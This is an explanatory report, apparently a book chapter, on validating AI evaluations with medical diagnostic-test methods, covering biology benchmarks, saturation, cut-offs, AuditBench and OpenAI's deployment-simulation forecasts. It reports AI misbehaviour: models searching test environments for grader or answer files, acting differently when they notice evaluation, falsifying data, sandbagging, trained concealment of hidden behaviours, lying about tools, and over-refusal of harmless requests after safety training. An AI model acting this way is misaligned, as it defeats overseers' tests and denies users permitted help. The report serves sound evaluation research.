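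A third comparison, suited to behaviour tests, is between versions of one model before and after safety training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for versions of an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on harmful requests, which it should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. A round of reinforcement learning (training by reward) raised correct refusals by 8.3% and lowered correct answers to harmless requests by 10.5%. The next stage, which merged in a version trained for general capability, lowered correct refusals by 4.4% and raised correct answers to harmless requests by 9.9%. All four figures are relative changes.

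The test clearly responds to safety training. Including harmless requests was important because part of the first change was a general reluctance to answer, which a test that only counted refusals would have recorded as pure improvement. The comparison cannot establish that the model would behave better outside the test. Reflection AI used a similar scoring rule in training and in the evaluation, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy that kind of judge.

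Comparing a model before and after safety training is also unsuitable for testing capability. Safety training usually makes a model withhold knowledge without removing it, so both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were probably "cases" on the DNA screening task, despite their opposite results.

The last source is a model that researchers have trained to have the trait, for example to lie about one subject. The researchers know the model has the trait because they trained it in, so such models are also useful for measuring detection rates. However, a trait deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

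In the BNP studies, the sample size was the number of patients. When an evaluation compares models, the sample size is the number of models, however many questions each one answers. Reflection AI compared 13 open-weight models on its biology tests and ran each model three times. The repeats make each model's score more precise but don't increase the sample size. Thirteen is a small sample, and seven of the models belong to three families (DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi). Related models are likely to share strengths and mistakes, so these 13 provide less evidence than 13 unrelated models would.

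### The Virology Capabilities Test as a known-groups study

The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a good example of careful construction. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the test's makers wanted to measure the practical knowledge that virologists pick up in laboratories and seldom write down. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with an image, and asks which factors matter or what to do next.

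The makers recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research, and just under six years on average. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who wrote it. The makers then gave the questions to non-experts with web access and dropped any that the non-experts could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The set focuses on methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons. It leaves out general cell biology and some material that the makers considered too hazardous.

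In the multiple-response format, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is right only if it includes every correct statement and no others. For the human baseline, virologists answered questions in the areas they considered their strongest.

| Who or what took the test | Questions | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with internet access only | 60 tasks from the VCT | 5.1% |
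| Virologists, in their own areas | Original set of 322 | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | Original set | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original set | 37.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | Original set | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Original set | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | VCT | about 54% |
| Virologists | Revised set, 107 text-only questions | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2, the best of 13 open-weight models | Revised set, text-only questions | 56.4% |

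The novice figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who based it on ten participants with backgrounds such as English, psychology and film. The last two rows come from Reflection AI, which used the July 2026 version. That version has 279 questions and a slightly larger text-only part than the original, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

The Phase I comparison is between the first two rows. Virologists got four times as many questions right as novices did, even though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and novices had up to an hour and a half. So the questions seem to require knowledge of virology that a determined person cannot quickly look up.

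However, part of this gap comes from how the questions were selected. The makers had already removed every question that non-experts could answer with a web search, so later novices with a web search were bound to do badly on the rest. This is like choosing the healthy controls in the BNP study for their low BNP. The comparison would be more convincing on questions that nobody had filtered this way.

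The strict scoring also makes the percentages look stranger than they are. Suppose every question had five statements and each judgment was independent. Under these simplified assumptions, the virologists' score of 22% would correspond to judging about 74% of statements correctly, and o3's 44% to about 85%. Random guessing gets a four-statement question right about once in 16 attempts, so the novices' 5.1% may be little better than chance.

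It is still odd that the known cases fail nearly four questions in five. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, and individual virologists were worse at identifying that consensus than the test's makers had expected. Models have trained on the writings of a whole field and are better at it. This seems plausible, and it means that "above expert level" on the VCT is easier to reach than it sounds. Gemini 1.5 Pro had already outscored the median virologist in February 2024. By the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 had outscored every virologist who had taken the test.

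The VCT paper says that the test does not measure hazardousness as such, because laboratories use all of the techniques every day for beneficial work. But it concludes that models can give the kind of troubleshooting advice that usually takes years of training. The multiple-response results support the narrower claim that models can recognise the advice experts agree on when it appears in a list.

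### Scores that separate the groups for the wrong reason

Two groups may score differently for reasons unrelated to the target condition. Reflection AI found an example while testing models on the VCT and two related question sets. The instructions showed the answer format with a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the scoring program treated those answers as missing. Without a correction, the scores would have separated models that copied the sign from models that did not. The company removed the sign from all answers before scoring.

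Such a problem usually shows up as a score that moves when something trivial changes. To check for this, evaluators can vary the layout of the answers, reorder the options or allow longer responses. They should also read a sample of the failures, because a person can easily spot correct answers in the wrong format that an average score would not reveal.

Memorised answers are harder to detect. During the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. The same pages could be in a model's training data if that data came from the web. Memorisation is likely if a model does much better on old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty, or if its score falls when someone rewords the questions. Picking the right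 options after the evaluator has deleted the question is also suspicious.

Keeping some questions back does not always help, because a random split of one dataset can leave the same flaw in both halves, as Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. If the experts who wrote a test tended to make true statements longer than false ones, a model that had learned to prefer long statements would do equally well on the withheld questions. A fairer check would use questions that other writers produced independently.

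Another weakness of tests in which models use a computer is that the models can look for the answers. On two DNA design tasks, Beam and some other models searched their test environment for files about the evaluation, including files whose names suggested graders or expected answers. They found nothing useful. Reflection AI learned of the searches only by reading the records of what the models did. A successful search would have looked like skill in the scores.

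In tests of deception, the most troublesome irrelevant cause is that a model may notice it is being tested. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum, reports results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. GPT-6 Astra falsified data much less often than OpenAI's Sol model, but it remarked much more often in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. The improvement may therefore reflect greater honesty, better behaviour under observation, or both. Evaluators could compare the falsification rate in transcripts with and without such remarks, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

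### When every model gets the same score

A test that separates the groups well at first can also saturate, meaning that it stops separating them because all the models of interest have become cases. In the simplest form of saturation, scores reach the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A better model could only tie that ExploitBench score.

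Scores can also saturate well below 100%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Reflection AI's five best models all scored between 60% and 61%. With 100 questions, the sampling error on each score is about five percentage points, so the ranking among the five is meaningless. All 13 models scored at least 48.3%, well above the human experts' 31%. If a developer used the expert score as its cut-off, all 13 would test positive, and the result would not help anyone decide which of them needs stronger safeguards.

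Scores may cluster like this because the models learned from similar data, the remaining questions are very hard, or some of the official answers are wrong. The last is a real possibility for the VCT, because SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer. If one in ten official answers were wrong, a virologist who answered every question correctly would score 90%. Independent experts could check for such errors by re-examining the questions that all the strongest models get wrong in the same way.

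Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that publicly described biology benchmarks had saturated rapidly and that, of the three developers used most, only the VCT had not. Eighteen months later, the published VCT scores of leading models are in the fifties. Scores can still rise, though how far depends on the answer key. SecureBio now runs its evaluations on models from nine companies with identical settings and publishes the results on a dashboard, partly to tell when a test has saturated.

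The opposite problem, a test on which nearly everyone scores zero, is less common but just as uninformative. In a small trial by Reflection AI, 17 of 20 novices working with an AI model scored zero on a planning task.

Whether a test has saturated depends on which models it is used on. A question set that can no longer separate the leading models may still separate small models that run on a phone. A developer of such models would need to repeat the known-groups comparison with models of that size.

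### What a Phase I result is worth

As with BNP, a negative result would have saved the expense of later studies. If the virologists had done no better than the novices on the VCT, SecureBio would have learned, before anyone paid for a laboratory study, that the questions were ambiguous or the answer key was poor. The same applies if a deception test gives equal scores to an honest model and one that researchers have trained to lie. A negative result counts against the test unless the study was at fault, for example because a model refused most of the questions or the researchers failed to instill the intended trait.

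Unlike a negative Phase I result, a low score for one model concerns the model rather than the test. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on the biology benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, whereas a high score is highly ambiguous. This is plausible if nobody could guide such work without knowing the answers. But it requires the test to have high sensitivity for dangerous models, which comparing virologists with film graduates cannot establish. Claude Opus 4's refusals also show that a knowledgeable model can easily get a low score.

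A positive Phase I result does not support a decision about any particular model, for the same reason that the first BNP study could not guide diagnosis. Developers need the VCT when they are unsure whether to add safeguards to a model, and a known-groups study excludes such models by design. The result also does not provide a cut-off. The virologists' score of 22.1% is a convenient reference point, but the comparison does not show that a model's danger or usefulness changes at that score.

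## Phase II: does a given score make the condition more likely?

A developer knows a new model's score and needs to find out whether the model is dangerous. Phase II therefore tests whether models that score high are dangerous, whereas Phase I tests whether dangerous models score high. Dangerous models can score high even if most high-scoring models are not dangerous. For example, nearly every model that could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus would do well on a virology test, but so might many models that could not, because they have learned from the same textbooks.

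To answer the Phase II question, evaluators must choose a cut-off, measure how accurately it sorts the models, and report the uncertainty in those measurements.

### One cut-off, two groups of models

In this invented example, a laboratory has a virology evaluation scored from 0 to 100, and it calls a model dangerous if the model could substantially help a novice cause serious harm. It collects 20 plainly dangerous models, which have specialist training and no refusals, and 20 plainly harmless ones, which are small and were trained on almost no biology. With a cut-off of 50, the evaluation correctly classifies 19 of the dangerous models and 18 of the harmless ones.

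The laboratory then applies the same cut-off to 60 borderline models about which its specialists disagree. A long and expensive investigation, used as the reference standard, finds that 12 of them are dangerous. The evaluation correctly flags nine of the 12 and clears 26 of the other 48.

| | 40 clear models | 60 borderline models |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are dangerous | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 19 of 20 (95%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
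| Specificity | 18 of 20 (90%) | 26 of 48 (54%) |
| Likelihood ratio, score of 50 or more | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| Likelihood ratio, score below 50 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Positive predictive value | 19 of 21 (90%) | 9 of 31 (29%) |
| Negative predictive value | 18 of 19 (95%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |

Among the borderline models, 22 of the 31 flagged are harmless, whereas someone who had seen only the first column would expect nine in ten flagged models to be dangerous.

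Predictive values depend on how common the condition is, so part of this fall would have happened even if the evaluation had worked equally well on both groups. The laboratory chose to make half of its first group dangerous, and when investigators set the numbers of cases and non-cases themselves, the likelihood ratio is the better figure to use. If the ratio of 9.5 had held among the borderline models, odds of 0.25 before the test would have become odds of about 2.4 after a high score, a probability of 70%. The lower share of dangerous models therefore explains the drop from 90% to 70%. The remaining drop, to 29%, happens because the cut-off works worse on these models.

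The negative predictive value barely changes, but this is weak reassurance because 80% of the borderline models were harmless to begin with. A low score only halves the probability of danger, from 20% to 10%, and three of the 29 cleared models are dangerous.

### Why borderline models are harder to sort

Plainly dangerous models might score 80 or 90 and plainly harmless ones 10 or 20, so a few points of random error rarely move a model across a cutoff of 50. The same error could easily move a model with a true score of 52 below the cutoff.

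In *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods*, Petraco, Dehbi and colleagues (2018) isolated this effect by simulating a finger scan for cholesterol and comparing it with a laboratory measurement, counting 5.7 millimoles per litre or more as high. In a group of 238 simulated people with widely spread cholesterol levels, the scan classified 95% correctly and a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 23.75. In a second group of 987, most of whom had levels close to the cut-off, the figures were 83% and 4.4. The scan's measurement error was practically the same in both groups, but its accuracy fell below 90% only for people between 5.2 and 6.3, and the second group had many more of them.

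AI evaluations have another problem, which the simulation leaves out. The finger scan and the laboratory both measure cholesterol, but a virology score measures something other than the ability to help a novice. A model could reliably score 65 because it has memorised the published literature, yet be harmless because it cannot tell what a confused beginner is doing wrong. Adding questions would reduce the random error in its score, but the model would still score 65.

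### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

The right cut-off depends on what people will do with the result. *Protocol for determining the diagnostic validity of physical examination maneuvers* (Somerville, Bryant and colleagues, 2013) describes two thresholds in a doctor's reasoning about a shoulder injury. The doctor drops the diagnosis and stops testing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and starts treatment without further tests if it is above the higher one. A test is useful if it can move a patient past one of these thresholds.

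A developer can reason about danger the same way. It releases the model with ordinary safeguards below the lower threshold, adds stronger safeguards or holds the model back above the upper one, and keeps investigating in between. A single cut-off seldom works well for both thresholds. *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* recommends high sensitivity for a fast-growing or high-risk disease, even if this produces many false positives, and high specificity when the treatment is risky.

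Suppose the laboratory tries two more cut-offs on its 60 borderline models.

| | Cut-off of 30 | Cut-off of 50 | Cut-off of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught, of 12 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Harmless models cleared, of 48 | 8 | 26 | 46 |
| Dangerous share of flagged models | 12 of 52 (23%) | 9 of 31 (29%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Dangerous share of cleared models | 0 of 8 | 3 of 29 (10%) | 8 of 54 (15%) |

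The cut-off of 30 is for ruling danger out. No dangerous model in this sample scores below it, but only eight models score that low, so the developer has to investigate or safeguard the other 52. Anthropic's "red line" tests need this kind of cut-off. The cut-off of 70 is for ruling danger in. Four of the six models above it are dangerous, which could justify an expensive response such as delaying a release, but a score below 70 is almost no evidence that a model is safe.

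A company choosing a model for routine programming usually wants to rule a capability in. The more serious mistake is to adopt a model that cannot do the work, so the company would set a high cut-off and accept passing over some capable models.

Reporting only "positive" or "negative" also loses information. In the invented data, five of the 12 dangerous models and 20 of the 48 harmless ones score between 50 and 69. These shares are equal, so the likelihood ratio for that band is 1. A model with a score of 60 tests positive at the middle cut-off, but its probability of being dangerous stays at 20%. For scores of 70 or more, the ratio is 8. Evaluators with enough models can publish a likelihood ratio for each band of scores and let readers apply their own thresholds.

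### How much extreme groups inflate accuracy in medicine

Medical researchers have measured how much a study's design changes its results, usually with the *diagnostic odds ratio*, which is the likelihood ratio for a positive result divided by the one for a negative result. The higher the odds ratio, the better the test separates cases from non-cases. Researchers divide the odds ratio from studies with some flaw by the odds ratio from studies of the same test without it. A result above 1 means the flaw makes the test look better.

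In 1999, Lijmer and colleagues compared 218 evaluations of medical tests this way. Studies that took diseased people from one source and controls from another had diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). For a test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, a threefold inflation would make both appear to be 87%.

In *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006), Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 487 different studies and split the control-group designs in two. Designs that compared severe cases with healthy controls gave odds ratios 4.9 times as high, while the other control-group designs gave odds ratios only 1.1 times as high. This fits the explanation that the bias comes more from leaving out the people between those extremes than from recruiting cases and controls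 separately.

But the evidence for the split is weak. Only five studies used severe cases and healthy controls, and the interval around 4.9 runs from 0.6 to 37.3. The five studies covered two tests, and the inflation was severe for a blood test for bacterial infection but much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol. Rutjes and colleagues also used a statistical method that lets the effect differ from test to test, which widens the intervals. They consider this method more appropriate than the earlier one, so the range that Lijmer and colleagues reported is probably too narrow.

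Some reviews find no inflation. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* dropped four studies with control groups and its results hardly changed, although the sensitivity in the remaining five could have been anywhere from 59% to 92%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a review of AI systems that detect dying bone in the hip, found the opposite of inflation. Sensitivity was 89% in the eight studies with healthy controls and 95% in the four whose controls had other diseases. The two groups of studies may well have differed in other respects, such as the quality of the AI system.

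Testing extreme groups usually makes a test look better, but nobody can predict by how much for a new test, so an evaluator can't apply a standard correction to the result from 40 clear models. In the invented example, the diagnostic odds ratio falls from 171 to 3.5, a factor of 48, which is a much larger drop than the medical averages. It isn't known whether the drop for real AI evaluations is larger or smaller than for medical tests.

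Medical fields also differ in how often they go beyond this stage. In Rutjes and colleagues' sample, 91% of studies tested a clinical group instead of separate cases and controls. Somerville and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of physical examinations for shoulder problems and classified one as Phase III.

### Choosing the cut-off after seeing the scores

The laboratory in the example could have picked a cut-off of 50 because it separated those 40 models best. Sackett and Haynes expect a cut-off chosen this way to do worse on new cases, and later researchers have measured how much worse it does.

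*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) pooled the answers of 44,503 people to a depression questionnaire and treated them as a complete population. It drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, from 100 to 1,000 people, and chose the best cut-off for each sample separately, as a real study would. Estimated sensitivity was too high, though less so in larger samples, while average estimated specificity was within one percentage point of the population value.

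Levis and colleagues also describe an earlier exercise of the same kind with a questionnaire about depression after childbirth. In samples of 100, the "best" cut-off ranged from 5 to 17, and the estimated sensitivity was 7 percentage points too high on average. In samples of 1,000, the cut-off ranged from 8 to 13, and the overestimate fell to 1 point. Published studies tend to be small. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires in which the median study had 194 participants, about 20 of them depressed.

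A study of 20 dangerous AI models would have about as many cases as that median study, and AI evaluators can adjust more than the cut-off. They can also change the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts per question, the tools available and the scoring rule. Each choice made after seeing the scores can fit the evaluation more closely to the particular models studied. Evaluators therefore have to fix all of these choices beforehand, along with the cut-off, or test them on fresh models. A developer can also derive the cut-off from the relative harm of the two mistakes, but it still needs fresh models to learn how often the mistakes occur.

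### Ten detections out of ten

Suppose a test catches all ten of the dangerous models that evaluators try it on. Its observed sensitivity is 100%. But a test that catches only 69% of dangerous models would still catch ten in a row about once in 40 attempts (0.69 multiplied by itself ten times is roughly 0.025). By the usual convention, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity therefore runs from 69% to 100%. If a test catches all of *n* cases, the lower limit is

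lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

The cut-off of 30 in the example detected all 12 dangerous models, so the lower limit for its sensitivity is 74%. Raising that limit to 95% would take 72 detections without a miss, and raising it to 99% would take about 370. The first-line medical test described by Korevaar and colleagues has a sensitivity of 99.9%. Demonstrating the same sensitivity in an AI evaluation would take about 3,700 dangerous models, more than any evaluator is likely to find or would want to create.

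Small numbers also limit what we can conclude from the invented comparison. The interval around 19 of 20 runs from 75% to 99.9%, and the interval around 9 of 12 runs from 43% to 95%. They overlap so much that the fall in sensitivity could be due to chance. The fall in specificity, from 18 of 20 to 26 of 48, is much harder to explain by chance.

All of these calculations assume that cases are independent, but related models are not. If the ten detected models came from two families, and members of a family always gave the same result, the evaluators would in effect have two detections out of two, and the lower limit would be 16%. Real families are not that uniform, so the appropriate lower limit is between 16% and 69%. A report should give the number of families next to the number of models so that readers can judge.

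### Detection rates for hidden behaviours

Evaluators can get more known cases by making them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They instilled each behaviour with either sample conversations that displayed it or 40,000 made-up documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method had models imitate answers that gave nothing away, and the harsher one also penalised confessions.

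In the test, another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then wrote ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. A judge model counted the investigation as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. With that tool, a helper model wrote many opening passages, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Training also made a large difference. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the milder method of training them not to confess, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the harsher one.

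These figures resemble sensitivities and show a strong spectrum effect. In ordinary conversation, the investigator identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The same investigator would have had a higher average on a collection with more models of the first kind. Nobody knows which mix resembles the behaviours that future models will hide, so Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on many kinds of model.

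The Phase II table also needs models without the condition, but all 56 models are cases. The success rates therefore give no specificity, and a likelihood ratio can't be calculated without it. The procedure could not easily supply one, because the investigator must write ten guesses whatever it finds and cannot report that a model is clean. A real auditor would have ten guesses and no judge who knew the answer. False alarms seem likely with some tools. One tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, and the altered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

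The sample is also effectively smaller than 56 models with 16 runs each, because every model in the main results is a version of Llama 3.3 70B and each behaviour appears in only four of them.

The researchers also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those 12 in the overall results, so the tools' scores are probably slightly inflated. This can't explain most of the best tool's advantage, because that tool reached 82.6% on document-trained models with the harsher training, none of which were among the 12. A larger concern is that these behaviours may be easier to find than accidental ones, because deliberate training of this kind changes a small part of a model that is fairly easy to interpret. However, a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might find more.

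### A mathematical model of missed danger

If evaluators knew a test's sensitivity, they could calculate how late they would notice a dangerous model. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a theoretical model of this. It assumes that danger lies on a single scale and that tests can be ranked by the level of danger they detect. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which is higher where testing is better. Evaluators estimate an AI model's danger as the highest level that any test detects. Because the paper assumes no false positives, this estimate can be too low but never too high.

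With a constant detection rate *k*, the probability that evaluators detect nothing above some threshold is

probability of a miss = exp(−k × distance of the model above the threshold)

When the rate varies along the scale, the exponent is the sum of the rates over the whole distance. The estimate of danger also lags behind the true level, by an average that approaches 1/*k* levels.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a danger scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. They compare a strong set of tests with a weak set whose detection rate is a quarter as high, and their results fit rates of about 2 and 0.5. If danger rises by one level per period, the strong tests detect that a model has crossed the threshold half a period late on average, and the weak tests one and a half periods late. When danger reaches the top of the scale, the chance that the weak tests have still missed the crossing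 is exp(−0.5 × 5), or 8%.

Next they suppose that evaluators have hardly any tests for dangers above level 6, so the rate there drops to 0.1. The weak tests now have a 41% chance of missing the crossing (exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4))). The strong tests have only a 9% chance of missing it, because they nearly always catch the model between levels 5 and 6. If evaluators instead put all the good tests above level 6, they detect danger about one period later and have little warning as models approach the threshold. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers.

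The formula multiplies the chances of failure at each level, which is valid only if failure at one level does not change the chance of failure at the next. That assumption is doubtful for the cases that matter most. A model that deliberately underperforms would probably do so on every test it recognised, so a long series of tests would be hardly better than one. Bova and colleagues list strategic underperformance among the barriers to testing and represent it as a lower detection rate at high levels of danger. That captures part of the problem but still treats the failures as independent.

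Bova and colleagues say that nobody can yet put real numbers into the model. They looked at Apollo Research's tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals through deception) and METR's tests of software and research tasks, and found no way to turn the published results into detection rates. Those results are mostly the share of tasks that an AI model completed or the share of responses that showed the behaviour, whereas a detection rate is how often a test reveals a danger that is really there. They add that real tests do produce false positives, and that the rate of false negatives may change as AI models become more capable. To estimate these rates, evaluators would need separate experiments on how well each test is calibrated, using AI models whose level of danger they had established by some other means.

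## Phase III for capability benchmarks and behaviour tests: checking scores against real use

Evaluators can compare test results with the truth more easily for everyday abilities and fairly common misbehaviour than for rare dangers, because people give models real work all the time and someone can check how it turned out. A Phase III study compares scores with those outcomes in situations where users are unsure what they will get.

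### A procedure for AI evaluations

Sackett and Haynes's conditions for a Phase III study translate fairly directly into steps for evaluating AI. For example, a company might want to know whether its automatic checks can identify which AI-written changes to its software are good enough to use.

1. Sample real use. The company takes every change that AI models propose in its own software over a month, or a random sample of them. If it picked the interesting ones, it would be like a clinic choosing which patients to enrol.
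2. Freeze the test. Before anyone looks at outcomes, the company writes down the model version, the instructions, the tools, the scoring rule and the cut-off.
3. Apply an independent reference standard to passes and failures alike. Senior programmers who did not write the checks review changes of both kinds.
4. Keep the assessors blind. The reviewers do not know whether a change passed the checks or which model wrote it.
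5. Keep the awkward cases. A rule fixed in advance covers crashes, refusals and changes on which the reviewers disagree.
6. Repeat the study elsewhere, with other software, other models and other reviewers.

The third step is the easiest to skip, because reviewing failures looks like a waste of highly paid programmers' time. But the company only needs to review a sample. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 changes pass the checks and the company has time for 400 reviews. It reviews a random 200 passes and a random 200 failures, and the programmers accept 100 of the passes and 20 of the failures. Scaled up, that is 300 good changes among the passes and 40 among the failures. Sensitivity is 300 of 340, or 88%, and specificity is 360 of 660, or 55%. If the company had reviewed only passes, it would know that half of them were good, but not how many good changes the checks rejected.

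The company can use a study like this to judge how far to trust the checks on the next change. It would need outcomes for many models to find out whether a model's benchmark score predicts how useful the model will be.

### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of this kind for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model proposes a change to the software, and an automatic grader runs tests on it. In real projects, maintainers decide whether to accept a change, and they may reject code that passes every test if it is hard to read or breaks something else.

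METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of those 47, so the reference standard is rather noisy. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which assumes that maintainers are as inconsistent about AI-written code as about human code. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate with this adjustment, and 35 points below without it.

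The maintainers reviewed only 31 of the changes that had failed the grader, in a pilot and a later check. METR counted the rest as rejections without review. The 31 changes covered 27 problems, and on one of these the grader had rejected a valid change. METR did not choose the 31 changes at random, and the 95% confidence interval around 1 in 27 runs from 0.1% to 19%.

METR reports no sensitivity or specificity, and its design cannot give firm figures for either. A rough calculation is still useful. The five models made about 465 usable attempts at 95 problems, and 265 passed the grader. Going by the unadjusted rates, the maintainers accepted about 100 of those. If 1 in 27 of the failures was also acceptable, the table looks like this:

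| | Maintainers would accept | Maintainers would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the grader | 100 | 165 | 265 |
| Failed the grader | 7 | 193 | 200 |

Sensitivity is then 93% and specificity 54%. If maintainers would actually accept 19% of the code that fails the grader, sensitivity would fall to 72% and specificity only to about 50%. The grader clearly passes a lot of code that maintainers would not accept, but the study does not show how much acceptable code it rejects.

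METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI models, but it did tell them that the changes had passed automatic tests, because the maintainers could not run their projects' usual testing tools. Telling them this breaks the fourth step, and if it had any effect, it probably made them more lenient. The sample also differs somewhat from real use, because the problems were old ones from the benchmark and each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise after feedback. METR therefore does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the faults.

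The gap between grader scores and maintainers' acceptance rates was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so a company cannot correct a published score just by subtracting 24 points. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than grader scores, but that difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the leading model at each date is counted.

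Graders on other benchmarks may reject far more good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. Some tests require details missing from the instructions, so correct solutions fail. Others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. Engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious, so it is unknown how many of the other 445 are broken.

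### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

With behaviour tests, the outcome to predict is usually a rate, such as how often a model lies to users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts such rates before a release and compares the forecasts with the actual rates afterwards.

The researchers take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. A grader, a version of GPT-5 with written instructions, labels the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the new model is released, the same grader labels a sample of its real replies. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 and, in retrospect, for earlier releases, using about 1.3 million conversations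 in all.

These are five of the 20 results for GPT-5.4:

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the simulation predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. The last row covers calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been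 about 2.5-fold.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods, one of which was OpenAI's existing test, which uses conversations chosen because they had led earlier models to misbehave. Pooled over three releases, there were 13 cases in which a misbehaviour's real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the existing test in 7 (54%). Three of the existing test's six misses were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore made no prediction. On all nine comparable categories for GPT-5.4, the only release whose outcomes the researchers had not seen beforehand, each method got seven directions right.

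The other method was to assume that nothing would change. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the simulation's forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. On the researchers' main measure of accuracy, the simulation was no better overall than assuming no change (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but a developer does not know in advance which categories those will be.

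OpenAI only partly froze the test. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Later it found two mistakes, including a wrong figure for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts (74 per 100,000 instead of 268) that had made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. Williams and colleagues disclose all this and no longer treat the advantage over the existing test as confirmed. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), is more favourable. It reports the advantage among categories that changed but omits that there was none overall.

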